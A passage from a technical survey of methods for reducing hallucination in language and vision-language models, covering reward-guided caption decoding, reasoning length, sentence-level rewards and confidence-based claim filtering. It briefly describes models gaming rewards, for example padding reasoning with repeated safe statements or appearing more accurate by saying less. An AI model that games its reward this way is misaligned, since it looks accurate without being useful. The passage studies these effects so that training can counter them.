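ViMaR was about four times as fast as VisVM, which scores 30 candidates at every sentence. It was also more than six times as fast as best-of-N, which is harder to explain because ViMaR's first stage samples just as many complete captions. GPT-4o's selection may account for some of the difference.

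The tests did not measure coverage. Human judges preferred ViMaR's captions to VisVM's in 64% of 300 comparisons. This suggests that the captions were not stripped of detail, but the judges may also have been responding to style.

### Searching for a strong enough intervention

MRGD and ViMaR generate many candidates and take the best. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that stops searching as soon as a candidate is good enough. It works on "phases", short phrases separated by punctuation or conjunctions. The decoder intervenes at the start of each phase because invented content was most frequent there in captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

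The reward is learned from the captioning model's own judgements. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA describe clean and noisy images, sometimes with prompts that encouraged speculation, then asked it whether each phrase matched the clean image. Its answers agreed with AMBER's evaluation tool on 87% of 3,407 samples. They then trained a small CLIP-based model to reproduce these answers, because asking LLaVA about every phrase during decoding would be too slow.

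For each phrase, the decoder first tries the five most likely opening tokens without any intervention. If a resulting phrase scores above the threshold (30 in the main experiments), the decoder accepts it. Otherwise it applies contrastive decoding, which penalizes tokens that would also be likely if the image were distorted. The decoder uses a small trial step to estimate the penalty strength, α, that it needs.

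Suppose a phrase scores 24 at α = 0 and 26 at α = 0.5. The reward is rising by 4 per unit of α, so reaching 30 should take another 1.0. The decoder adds a 10% margin to that increase and tries α = 1.6. If the reward doesn't rise in the trial step, the decoder moves on to the next opening token, and if no phrase passes, it falls back on the best one from the first round. The reward rose with α in 115 of the 145 groups of sentences checked.

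On AMBER, this halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's invented share, from 7.8% to 3.9%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. LLaVA-Next lost much more coverage, falling from 55.8% to 45.3%, but coverage rose slightly for the other two models tested. At a threshold of 30, decoding took four times as long as with M3ID, another contrastive decoder. Lower thresholds were faster but produced more hallucinations.

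Zhang and colleagues report a higher share of invented objects for MRGD, 4.4%, than for their own method, phase-wise self-reward. But the figures in that row of their table match MRGD's results for a different captioning model, SmolVLM-2. On LLaVA-1.5, MRGD at w = 0.75 or w = 1 had fewer invented objects and higher coverage than phase-wise self-reward, though it depends on external preference data, which phase-wise self-reward doesn't need.

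Training can reach similar accuracy without a search at inference. On Object HalBench, another captioning test, phase-wise self-reward cut LLaVA-1.5's invented share from 22.6% to 4.1%. The training method INFUSE, from *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026), cut it to 3.7%.

### Why accuracy alone favours saying less

A captioning model can improve its accuracy score by saying less, just as a model writing text can improve its factual precision. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that invented objects become more frequent towards the end of a caption, so stopping early is especially effective. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), an intervention that reduced invented objects also shortened captions from 61 words to 30 and lowered recall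 from 78% to 70%.

Caption length doesn't always reveal a loss of coverage. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained to hallucinate less. One, RLAIF-V, cut the invented share from 14.4% to 3.4% and wrote slightly longer captions than the original model, but it named 2.2 kinds of object per caption instead of 3.2. Repetition makes up the length, and it also makes the score look better, because each further mention of a real object lowers the invented share.

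Lee then made the original model end its captions earlier, until its recall matched that of each trained version. For three of the four versions, ending captions earlier was enough to reproduce 58% to 86% of the reduction in invented objects. Forcing those three versions to write more recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, so they had not simply stopped too soon.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, found a similar pattern in six inference-time methods. On COCO images, the share of captions with an invented object had a correlation of 0.73 with recall. Two methods kept their recall while hallucinating less, both developed by some of the same researchers. The same pattern appears within a single system, phase-wise self-reward. When Zhang and colleagues removed its contrastive decoding, the invented share fell slightly further, to 3.5%,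 but coverage dropped from 48.2% to 41.7%.

### How much the second reward helps

MRGD's result at w = 0.25 on COCO is good evidence that a second reward can help. The invented share fell by half while coverage stayed at the level of greedy decoding, so saying less cannot explain the gain. However, the search had to sample 30 sentences for each one it kept.

But the average share of invented objects can fall while more captions contain one. On AMBER, the same weight lowered that share from 7.6% to 6.5% but raised the proportion of captions with at least one invented object from 31.8% to 37.7%. The second figure may matter more to a blind user who relies on the description to cross a room.

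The coverage reward also depends on what its detector can recognize. When Mañas and colleagues replaced the detector with DETR at w = 0.5, coverage rose from 78.6% to 82.0% on COCO but fell from 60.8% to 53.5% on AMBER. DETR's standard version was trained on COCO's object categories, which probably explains the difference. With either detector, the coverage reward does not measure whether a caption gets colours, numbers or positions right, and MRGD's tests covered only objects.

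Other researchers have since used the same pair of rewards to train captioning models. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards completeness and correctness, while *BalCapRL* (2026) splits captions into single assertions and computes precision and recall from them. Even with both rewards, a caption can be correct without being useful, and the writing can get worse, so *BalCapRL* counts usefulness as part of precision and adds a separate reward for the quality of the language.

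## Scoring the steps of a chain of reasoning

All the systems described so far use a score to decide which text to keep. A model can also use extra computation without a score, by reasoning for longer before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to write out a chain of intermediate steps, and longer chains have brought large gains in mathematics and programming. If longer chains also reduced hallucination, a reward would be less necessary.

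### Longer reasoning without a reward

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models that had no access to outside sources such as search engines. Six, including GPT-5 and o3-mini, have a setting for reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 accept a budget of reasoning tokens. For the other five, all small open models, the researchers appended "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

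The questions included 800 from SimpleQA, such as who received a certain award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble ordinary web searches. Another 824 came from FRAMES and require the model to combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Most prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-4o mini graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

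More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budgets had stopped its reasoning early.

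Hallucination rates changed more, and in both directions:

| Model | Increase in reasoning | Change in hallucination rate on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | More than 8 times | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | From 300 to 3,300 tokens | More than +15 points |
| o3-mini | More than 8 times | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | More than 8 times | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | From low to high effort | −4.4 points |
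| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | From 530 to 1,580 tokens | More than −12 points |

Most of the change in hallucinations came from changes in how often the models answered. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new hallucinations on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a question, it switched to "I don't know" in 93% of cases and to the right answer in 7%.

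The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b gives some idea of how this happens. In one chain, the model wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also found that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the chain at high effort and 46% at low effort. But the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared later when counted in tokens. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that the model settles on an answer sooner at high effort.

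Sampling many chains and taking the most common answer did no better on accuracy. Using 15 chains instead of one reduced hallucination for all five models in this test, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, but again mostly because the models abstained more. The largest accuracy gain on SimpleQA was about 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gekhman and colleagues found similar results for majority voting over short answers.

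Some reasoning helps models answer factual questions. Moving GPT-5 from minimal to low effort, which added about 480 tokens of reasoning, raised its accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1% to 41.4% and cut its hallucination rate from 24.5% to 14.9%. The gains leveled off at higher effort.

These experiments ended in March 2026, and their newest model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. GPT-5's SimpleQA score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones, stayed at about 52% as its reasoning grew tenfold. It therefore followed the same pattern as the rest of the 14 models, but the results don't show whether later models make better use of long reasoning.

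### The information ceiling

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. It concerns facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as an obscure person's birthday. Let c be the question, A its correct answer, and m the number of equally likely candidates. A procedure that only queries a fixed model M and processes the replies produces a final answer R. Since everything the procedure learns about A comes through M,

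I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Longer reasoning or majority voting can make better use of the information in the model but cannot add to it. A standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this into a minimum error rate:

P(R is wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday, m is 365. If the training data contained nothing about the person's birthday, the mutual information is zero and the bound is 1 − 0.69/5.90 = 0.88, no matter how long the model reasons. (The bound is loose, as a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.)

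The inequality counts an abstention as an error, so it doesn't determine the hallucination rate, which also depends on how often the model answers. Suppose a model gets 20% of all questions right. If it answers 40% of all questions, it hallucinates on 20%. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 60% and it still gets 20% right, it hallucinates on 40%.

The argument also does not show how close real models are to the ceiling. Gekhman and colleagues' probe results suggest that models leave some of their information unused, and a learned score could help extract it. Raising the ceiling requires information from an outside source, such as a larger model or a search engine.

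On 200 questions about hard-to-find facts, more reasoning helped GPT-5 mini only when it could use the search engine. With search, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and its hallucination rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by over 10 points.

### What training on the final answer reinforces

Long chains of reasoning contain false statements even when the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually relies on an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. If the answer is correct, the update makes the whole chain more likely, including any false statements.

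Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured what becomes of those errors. They trained six open models with GRPO on 3,609 trivia questions and, separately, on 3,609 questions about a collection of articles and stories. From chains that had reached the right answer, GPT-4.1 mini extracted false statements, one per question. In their illustration, a chain correctly names Mount Everest as the answer but places it in Arizona along the way. Each false statement became one option in a multiple-choice question, and the experimenters recorded how often the model picked it at different points in training. The memorization score is

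average recall after the update − recall just before it.

Recall rose by 4.8 points on average for false statements in rewarded chains, and by 0.2 points for false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set.

Retracting a false statement later in the chain made almost no difference to its score. On the trivia questions, retracted and unretracted statements scored within 0.18 points of each other for every model.

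The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, probably because of how GRPO calculates the size of an update. The size depends on each chain's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight chains are right, each of the six gets an advantage of 0.58. If only one is right, that chain gets 2.6, so the update reinforces any false statements in it more than four times as strongly.

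After the training reinforced a false statement, the models also abstained less, choosing "None of the above" 7 points less often when it was an option. A mild penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers often add to GRPO, lowered the memorization score by only 0.5 points.

A model that picks a false statement from a list may not write it unprompted, although the models' probability of writing these statements also rose. An increase of 5 points is modest, but the models had many statements to memorize, since 25% to 55% of the sentences in the chains contained a false statement.

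Training on self-generated reasoning therefore seems to need a penalty for false sentences in successful chains, even those retracted later in the chain. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that such a penalty might also suppress the trial and error that makes long reasoning effective in mathematics.

### Rewarding each sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (a paper they later retitled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), describe a training method with this kind of penalty, called FSPO. Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A verification model, HHEM-2.1, compares every sentence of the chain with the passages and gives it a score of 1 if they entail it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. Phrases such as "Wait" get a 0. For a chain of N sentences,

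reward = answer score + (sum of sentence scores) / N,

where the answer score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A chain with a correct answer and sentence scores of 1, 1, 0 and −1 earns 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

GRPO turns this reward into an advantage and normally applies it to every token in the chain. FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for sentences whose score has the opposite sign. If the chain in the example has an advantage of 0.8, the contradicted sentence gets −0.8 and the other three keep 0.8. If a chain's advantage is negative, the sentences that the passages support get a positive advantage. FSPO can thus discourage a false sentence in a successful chain and encourage a true one in a failed chain. Because the verifier judges each sentence separately, a false sentence is penalized even if the chain later retracts it.

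The training set contained about 8,000 math problems, scored only on the answer, and 2,000 questions that require several facts. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 38.2 → 58.4 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA (picking the true answer of two) | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
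| HalluQA (truthful answers, in Chinese) | 39.5 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 65.2 → 89.5 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 35.7 → 75.5 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The improvements on HaluEval-QA are hard to interpret. Guessing would score about 50%, and two of the models started well below that, which suggests that some of their answers were in the wrong format. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the right format. The same problem affects Li and Ng's evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, because one small reasoning model scored only 11.6% on this test. It has less effect on the comparison between two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 (70.6%) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (51.8%).

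The table also doesn't show how much the sentence scores contributed, since ordinary reinforcement learning would have raised some of these numbers too. To test this, Li and Ng trained two other versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, one with the answer reward alone and one with the averaged sentence scores but no sign reversal. FSPO did better than both on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. Li and Ng did not repeat this comparison for the other models.

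### Resampling from the first unfaithful sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, use sentence rewards on smaller reasoning models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their method, FaithRL, targets contextual hallucination. The model answers questions about a given passage, and a sentence is "faithful" if the passage supports it. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave faithful answers to 67% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were faithful in every sentence.

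FaithRL uses the same verifier as FSPO but combines the scores differently. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence in the chain gets −1, including the faithful ones. If the answer is right, each faithful sentence gets 1 and each unfaithful sentence gets −1, minus penalties for repetition.

FaithRL penalizes repetition because a model can collect sentence rewards by padding its chain with safe statements. During training, one model had to work out which of two films had the director who was born earlier. It kept restating who had directed which film and never compared the birth dates. FaithRL compares each new sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the two are nearly identical in meaning, it subtracts 0.2, and the penalty grows by another 0.2 each time the chain returns to the same sentence. It separately penalizes repeated strings of words.

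When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL also keeps the faithful opening before it and has the model write a new continuation. It adds both versions to the training group for comparison. If the original gets a reward of −1 and the new version gets 1, their effects on the shared opening cancel out, and the update applies to the part where they differ.

The results below are averages over five question-answering sets. "Faithful" is the share of answers that another language model judged to be supported by the passage, and "answer score" measures word overlap with the reference answer.

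| Training | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B: faithful / answer score | Qwen3-0.6B: faithful / answer score | Qwen3-1.7B: faithful / answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| Answer reward only (GRPO) | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL scored highest on both measures for all three models. Nie and colleagues report average gains over the best rival of 7.29% in answer score and 1.73% in faithfulness, but the actual differences average about 4.4 and 1.3 points, so the reported figures are probably relative percentages. The answer-only runs may be a weak baseline, because training the DeepSeek model on correct answers lowered its answer score by 6 points.

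Much of the improvement came from resampling. Without it, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, only one point above the untrained model, and its answer score fell from 62.3% to 54.3%. Sentence rewards alone improved the answers but hardly made them more faithful. Resampling still depends on the verifier, whose verdicts determine where the system cuts the reasoning.

On the news questions, the share of unfaithful sentences in the DeepSeek model's chains of reasoning also fell, from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. The chains were much shorter with FaithRL. During training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 231 tokens per sample, compared with 1,805 with the answer-only reward.

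There is less evidence that this carries over to facts about the world. After FaithRL, the DeepSeek model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 34.6% to 39.7%, but a simpler method that trained the model to imitate a larger one reached 41.1%. The model's score on HaluEval-QA rose from 45.9% to 50.1% after FaithRL, about what guessing would achieve.

### Step scores at inference, in mathematics

FSPO and FaithRL have used their sentence scores only in training. The trained model writes a single chain, and no verifier checks it, so these experiments don't show whether the same scores could be used to pick the most factual of several chains at inference.

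Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested step scores at inference using best-of-N. They measured whether the chosen chain had the right final answer, and did not count false statements. They compared four kinds of scorer. One directly outputs a number for the whole chain. Another does so for each step, and the lowest step score becomes the chain's score. The other two write out a check of the chain, either as a whole or step by step, and then give a verdict of "Yes" or "No". Their score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several written checks.

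Given 16 chains per math problem from Qwen2.5-7B, the direct step scorer chose correct answers more often than the direct whole-chain scorer. The smaller of two whole-chain scorers did worse than a simple majority vote. Among the scorers that write out a check, the whole-chain version did slightly better than the step version. All of these scorers learned from human judgements of individual steps or final answers, which are easier to make in math because a person can usually tell exactly where a solution went wrong.

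### Step scores at inference, in other subjects

The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from 14 fields, including law, health and history. The direct step scorer was no better than the direct whole-chain scorer. The scorer that writes a check of the whole chain was the most reliable, and the one that writes a check of each step did worst.

This also held for graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both kinds of written check beat the direct scorers. The whole-chain check scored higher than the step-by-step check on chains from one model and matched it on chains from another. The best scorer is also the slowest, taking 0.057 seconds per chain compared with 0.0005 for the direct scorers.

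These questions are closer to factual writing than math problems are, but they test both recall and reasoning. A scorer can also pick the right option from a chain that contains false statements.

### Why long chains are risky for step scores

Lee and colleagues argue that step scorers become less reliable as chains get longer, because they can make a mistake at each step. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, and rejects a chain whenever it rejects a step, it will reject 10% of sound chains with five steps and 45% of those with thirty. They prove more generally that the squared error of the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, assuming that the errors on single steps are large enough on average and not too strongly correlated. For whole-chain scorers, the error stays below a fixed limit, given an assumption about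 its variance.

The measurements only partly fit this explanation. Across subjects, the advantage of the step-by-step written check over majority voting shrank as the average number of steps grew (a correlation of −0.61), but for the direct step scorer the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The direct scorer also performed about the same whether it used the lowest step score or the average. If single mistakes were the main problem, averaging should have helped, because one bad score affects an average less than a minimum.

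Another cause is that chains sometimes recover from a mistake. In the math tests, 15% of chains contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. Step scorers did badly on these because they are trained on the assumption that everything after the first mistake is also wrong. Rejecting such a chain is an error if the user only needs the final answer, but it may be the right decision if the user also wants to rely on the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that it would also be right when choosing chains to train on.

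The labels were a further problem. People had judged the steps in the math data, but Llama-3.1-70B judged those in MMLU-Pro, because expert judgements of long chains in law or medicine are expensive. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the math labels, the direct step scorer got much worse. The scorer that writes out a step-by-step check coped with this noise, but it had trained mostly on shorter chains than it later had to judge. Lee and colleagues had kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error, and checks of long chains often failed this test. Relabeling with a stronger model and loosening the filter did not fix the problem.

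FSPO and FaithRL also depend on automatic verdicts. The HHEM-2.1 verifier had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% when compared with human annotations of 200 responses. It also needs a passage to compare each sentence with, and an open question doesn't come with one. RLFR instead takes its scores from a probe on the model's activations.

Lee and colleagues recommend direct step scores for short chains with clean labels, and written checks of the whole chain for long chains or mixed subjects. Their advice is for choosing between complete chains, which requires combining the step scores into one number. Using the lowest score makes sense for a proof, because one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. But a biography with one wrong date is still mostly right, so a system can use each claim's score separately to flag or remove the date. A mistaken score then affects one claim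 instead of the whole answer.

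## Scoring each claim's confidence and dropping the doubtful ones

A system needs a confidence score for each claim to remove a single doubtful date from a biography, and the model that wrote the claims can supply those scores. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained models to list their claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. Their system, CURE, drops claims whose confidence is below a threshold and writes the answer from the rest. It needs web searches to label its training data, but not at inference.

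### How CURE builds an answer

The model first reasons about the question, proposes claims and comments on how sure it is of each. It then lists the claims as self-contained statements with their confidences. In one of the sample answers that demonstrate the format, about Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886, the claim that "two demonstrators were killed" at a strike the day before the riot has a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that "several demonstrators" were killed has 0.95.

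The system keeps every claim whose confidence reaches the threshold, which was 0.8 in the main experiments. Finally, it prompts the model to turn these claims into continuous text, with the confidence printed after each one.

Suppose the model lists ten claims about an invented botanist:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He was a botanist | 0.99 | Yes |
| He was Austrian | 0.95 | Yes |
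| He studied in Vienna | 0.92 | Yes |
| He specialized in alpine mosses | 0.88 | Yes |
| He taught in Graz | 0.85 | No |
| He published a flora of Tyrol | 0.78 | Yes |
| He travelled to the Caucasus | 0.70 | Yes |
| He won a gold medal in Paris | 0.55 | No |
| He was born on 3 May 1871 | 0.40 | No (1873) |
| He died in Salzburg | 0.30 | No |

Raising the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Claims kept | Precision | True claims kept |
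|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 75% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 100% | 3 of 6 |

The first step, raising the threshold to 0.5, removes only false claims. The step to 0.8 removes two true claims and one false one. The false claim about Graz remains until the threshold reaches 0.9, which also removes the true claim about mosses. These invented confidences have an AUC of 0.92, far better than CURE achieved, so real filtering loses more true claims for each false one it removes.

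### What each training stage rewards

The first stage teaches the format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote about 3,000 sample answers, and VeriScore, an automatic checker, compared their claims with retrieved evidence. A larger Llama model then changed the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The model learns to imitate these answers, then trains with GRPO on a "feasibility" reward, which is higher if the answer is relevant, its claims are checkable and the list matches the reasoning before it.

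The second stage trains calibration. For each prompt, the system samples four answers and picks the one with the worst Brier score, which is the average of (z − p)², where p is a claim's confidence and z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The larger model corrects the confidences in this answer without changing the claims. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts, then makes the corrected version more likely than the original. Since both versions contain the same claims, the model learns only from the difference in confidence.

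The third stage uses GRPO again, with a reward for factuality:

reward = Σ (z − 0.6).

A true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. The botanist's ten claims would score 6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and the six true ones alone would score 2.4. An answer that breaks the feasibility rules scores −1. The update applies only to the words of the claims, so this stage doesn't directly change how the model states its confidence.

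Liu and Wang also tried rewarding factuality and calibration together. As the share of true claims grew, the model could get most of the calibration reward by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to cause hallucinations, the combined reward reached 83.9% accuracy with 16 samples per prompt, against 84.4% for CURE, and an AUC of 0.620, against 0.667. Training for the two separately therefore mainly improved the confidence scores.

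### CURE's results by stage

Accuracy here is factual precision, as judged by VeriScore.

| After this stage | LongFact: accuracy / AUC | Biographies: accuracy / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 74.5% / 0.591 | 45.7% / 0.691 |
| Imitating sample answers | 85.1% / 0.655 | 51.5% / 0.620 |
| Feasibility | 83.7% / 0.598 | 49.2% / 0.618 |
| Calibration | 89.8% / 0.656 | 64.7% / 0.688 |
| Factuality | 90.2% / 0.669 | 65.9% / 0.676 |

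On FactBench, accuracy was 78.1% after the feasibility stage, 82.5% after calibration and 84.4% after factuality training. The AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.648 and then 0.667.

Calibration raised accuracy on biographies by 15.5 points, even though the examples in each training pair differ only in their confidence scores. The most likely explanation is that better scores let the filter remove more false claims. The stage that directly rewards true claims added only 0.4 to 1.9 points.

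CURE also beat L2RF, an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards precision, detail and relevance, by 7 points on FactBench, 11 on LongFact and 19 on biographies. The two methods weren't scored in quite the same way, because VeriScore extracted L2RF's claims from finished answers but checked CURE's claims from the model's own list. Any mistakes CURE makes when turning that list into text therefore don't count.

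Liu and Wang measure recall on a benchmark with reference lists of facts and report it only in a chart. They conclude that CURE improves accuracy without substantially reducing recall, and that it balances the two better than the base model or L2RF. But the accuracy in the chart is an average over the other three benchmarks, so accuracy and recall were measured on different questions. Raising the penalty for each claim from 0.6 to 1.0 in training did reduce recall, as expected, since a true claim then adds nothing to the reward.

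### Reasoning freely and answering cautiously

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to the reasoning itself. A reasoning model may need to consider doubtful facts while working out an answer, but it doesn't have to include them in the answer. Calibration-Aware Generation (CAG) trains the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable, unreliable or not verifiable, and then to write an answer based on the reliable steps in the same pass.

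The training labels again come from VeriScore, which computes the share of a step's claims that search results support. A step counts as reliable if this share reaches a cutoff. Cutoffs of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, so a step can count as reliable even when search results don't support half of its claims. GPT-5 then revises the model's original answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, and the model learns from both the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. Smaller models get a second round of training, in which they write their own answers and learn to match a larger model's prediction for each token.

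The cutoff is built into the training labels, so a user cannot adjust it for each request as they can with CURE. The table gives averages over five benchmarks before and after training, with recall and F1 calculated at K as in the first section.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% | 65.6% → 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the second round | 60.2% → 69.7% | 79.4% → 76.8% | 65.6% → 70.6% |
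| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% | 67.5% → 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% | 61.5% → 71.8% |

Llama's higher recall probably doesn't depend on the labels, since ordinary reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward raised recall slightly more, to 80.6%. But that method barely changed Llama's precision.

Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, but its recall fell by only about 1 point. This may be partly because an answer with more than K supported claims can lose some of them without lowering recall.

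Qwen3-14B performed best when trained on both labelled reasoning and revised answers, with an average F1 of 73.1%. Labelled reasoning with the original answers gave 68.0%, and revised answers without labels gave 69.7%. Luo and colleagues also switched some labels at random. Answers grew longer when steps labelled "unreliable" were relabelled "reliable" and shorter when the reverse happened, so the labels influence what the model writes.

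### Making a claim less specific

Deleting "born on 3 May 1871" also discards the rough date, which the model may well know. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, which they call selective abstraction. It uses only prompts, so it also works with models that outsiders cannot train:

1. The model splits its answer into claims and gives each a confidence.
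2. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of more general versions, each implied by the one before.
3. It scores these versions, and the system picks the most specific one above the threshold. If none passes, the system deletes the claim.
4. The model turns the selected claims into continuous text.

The botanist's date of birth might produce this series (again with invented confidences):

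| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on 3 May 1871 | 0.40 |
| Born in May 1871 | 0.45 |
| Born in 1871 | 0.60 |
| Born in the 1870s | 0.85 |
| Born in the 19th century | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the answer gives his decade of birth as the 1870s, which is true even though the original date was wrong. If the other doubtful claims are still deleted, five of the answer's six claims are now true, instead of four out of five. With a threshold of 0.9, the answer gives only his century of birth, the 19th.

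Counting claims would treat all five versions as equal, so Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows down its subject:

information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type).

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information, and "born in England" carries 0.28. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains.

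They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on biographies and on LongFact. To compare methods across thresholds, they plotted the share of unsupported claims against coverage and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, compared with deleting the same doubtful claims.

At equal coverage, abstraction produced a lower share of unsupported claims than chain-of-verification, in which a model drafts an answer, checks it and revises it. The difference averaged 15.6 percentage points on biographies and 20.6 on LongFact, ranging from 0.8 for gpt-oss-120b on biographies to 39.6 for GPT-5.2 on LongFact. With a simpler method, in which the model freely revised each doubtful claim without writing a series first, the area was only about 7% to 8% larger than with abstraction. Most of the advantage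 over chain-of-verification may therefore come from revising claims one at a time.

High confidence thresholds can remove most of the information in a text. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, 70% of the claims were unsupported. A threshold of 75 out of 100 reduced this to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced it to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, and the remaining text included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

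The method is also slow. On ten biographies, it raised gpt-oss-120b's average time from 109 to 281 seconds. But setting the model to high reasoning effort took 231 seconds and lowered the share of unsupported claims only from 80.9% to 79.3%. Abstraction at a threshold of 80 lowered that share to 64.2% and kept 76% of the information.

### When the score comes from the model that made the claim

Using a model's own confidence is convenient, but the same false belief can produce both a claim and a high score for it. Deletion and abstraction don't affect claims that score above the threshold, so these errors remain. At a threshold of 75, the Cukor biography still credited him with *Bringing Up Baby*, which Howard Hawks directed.

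How the confidence is obtained also matters. On gpt-oss-120b's biographies, written confidences had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.69 for the best score based on token probabilities. Ranking claims by the model's probability of answering "True" gave 0.35, worse than guessing, although this method had worked well for Gekhman and colleagues on short answers from smaller models.

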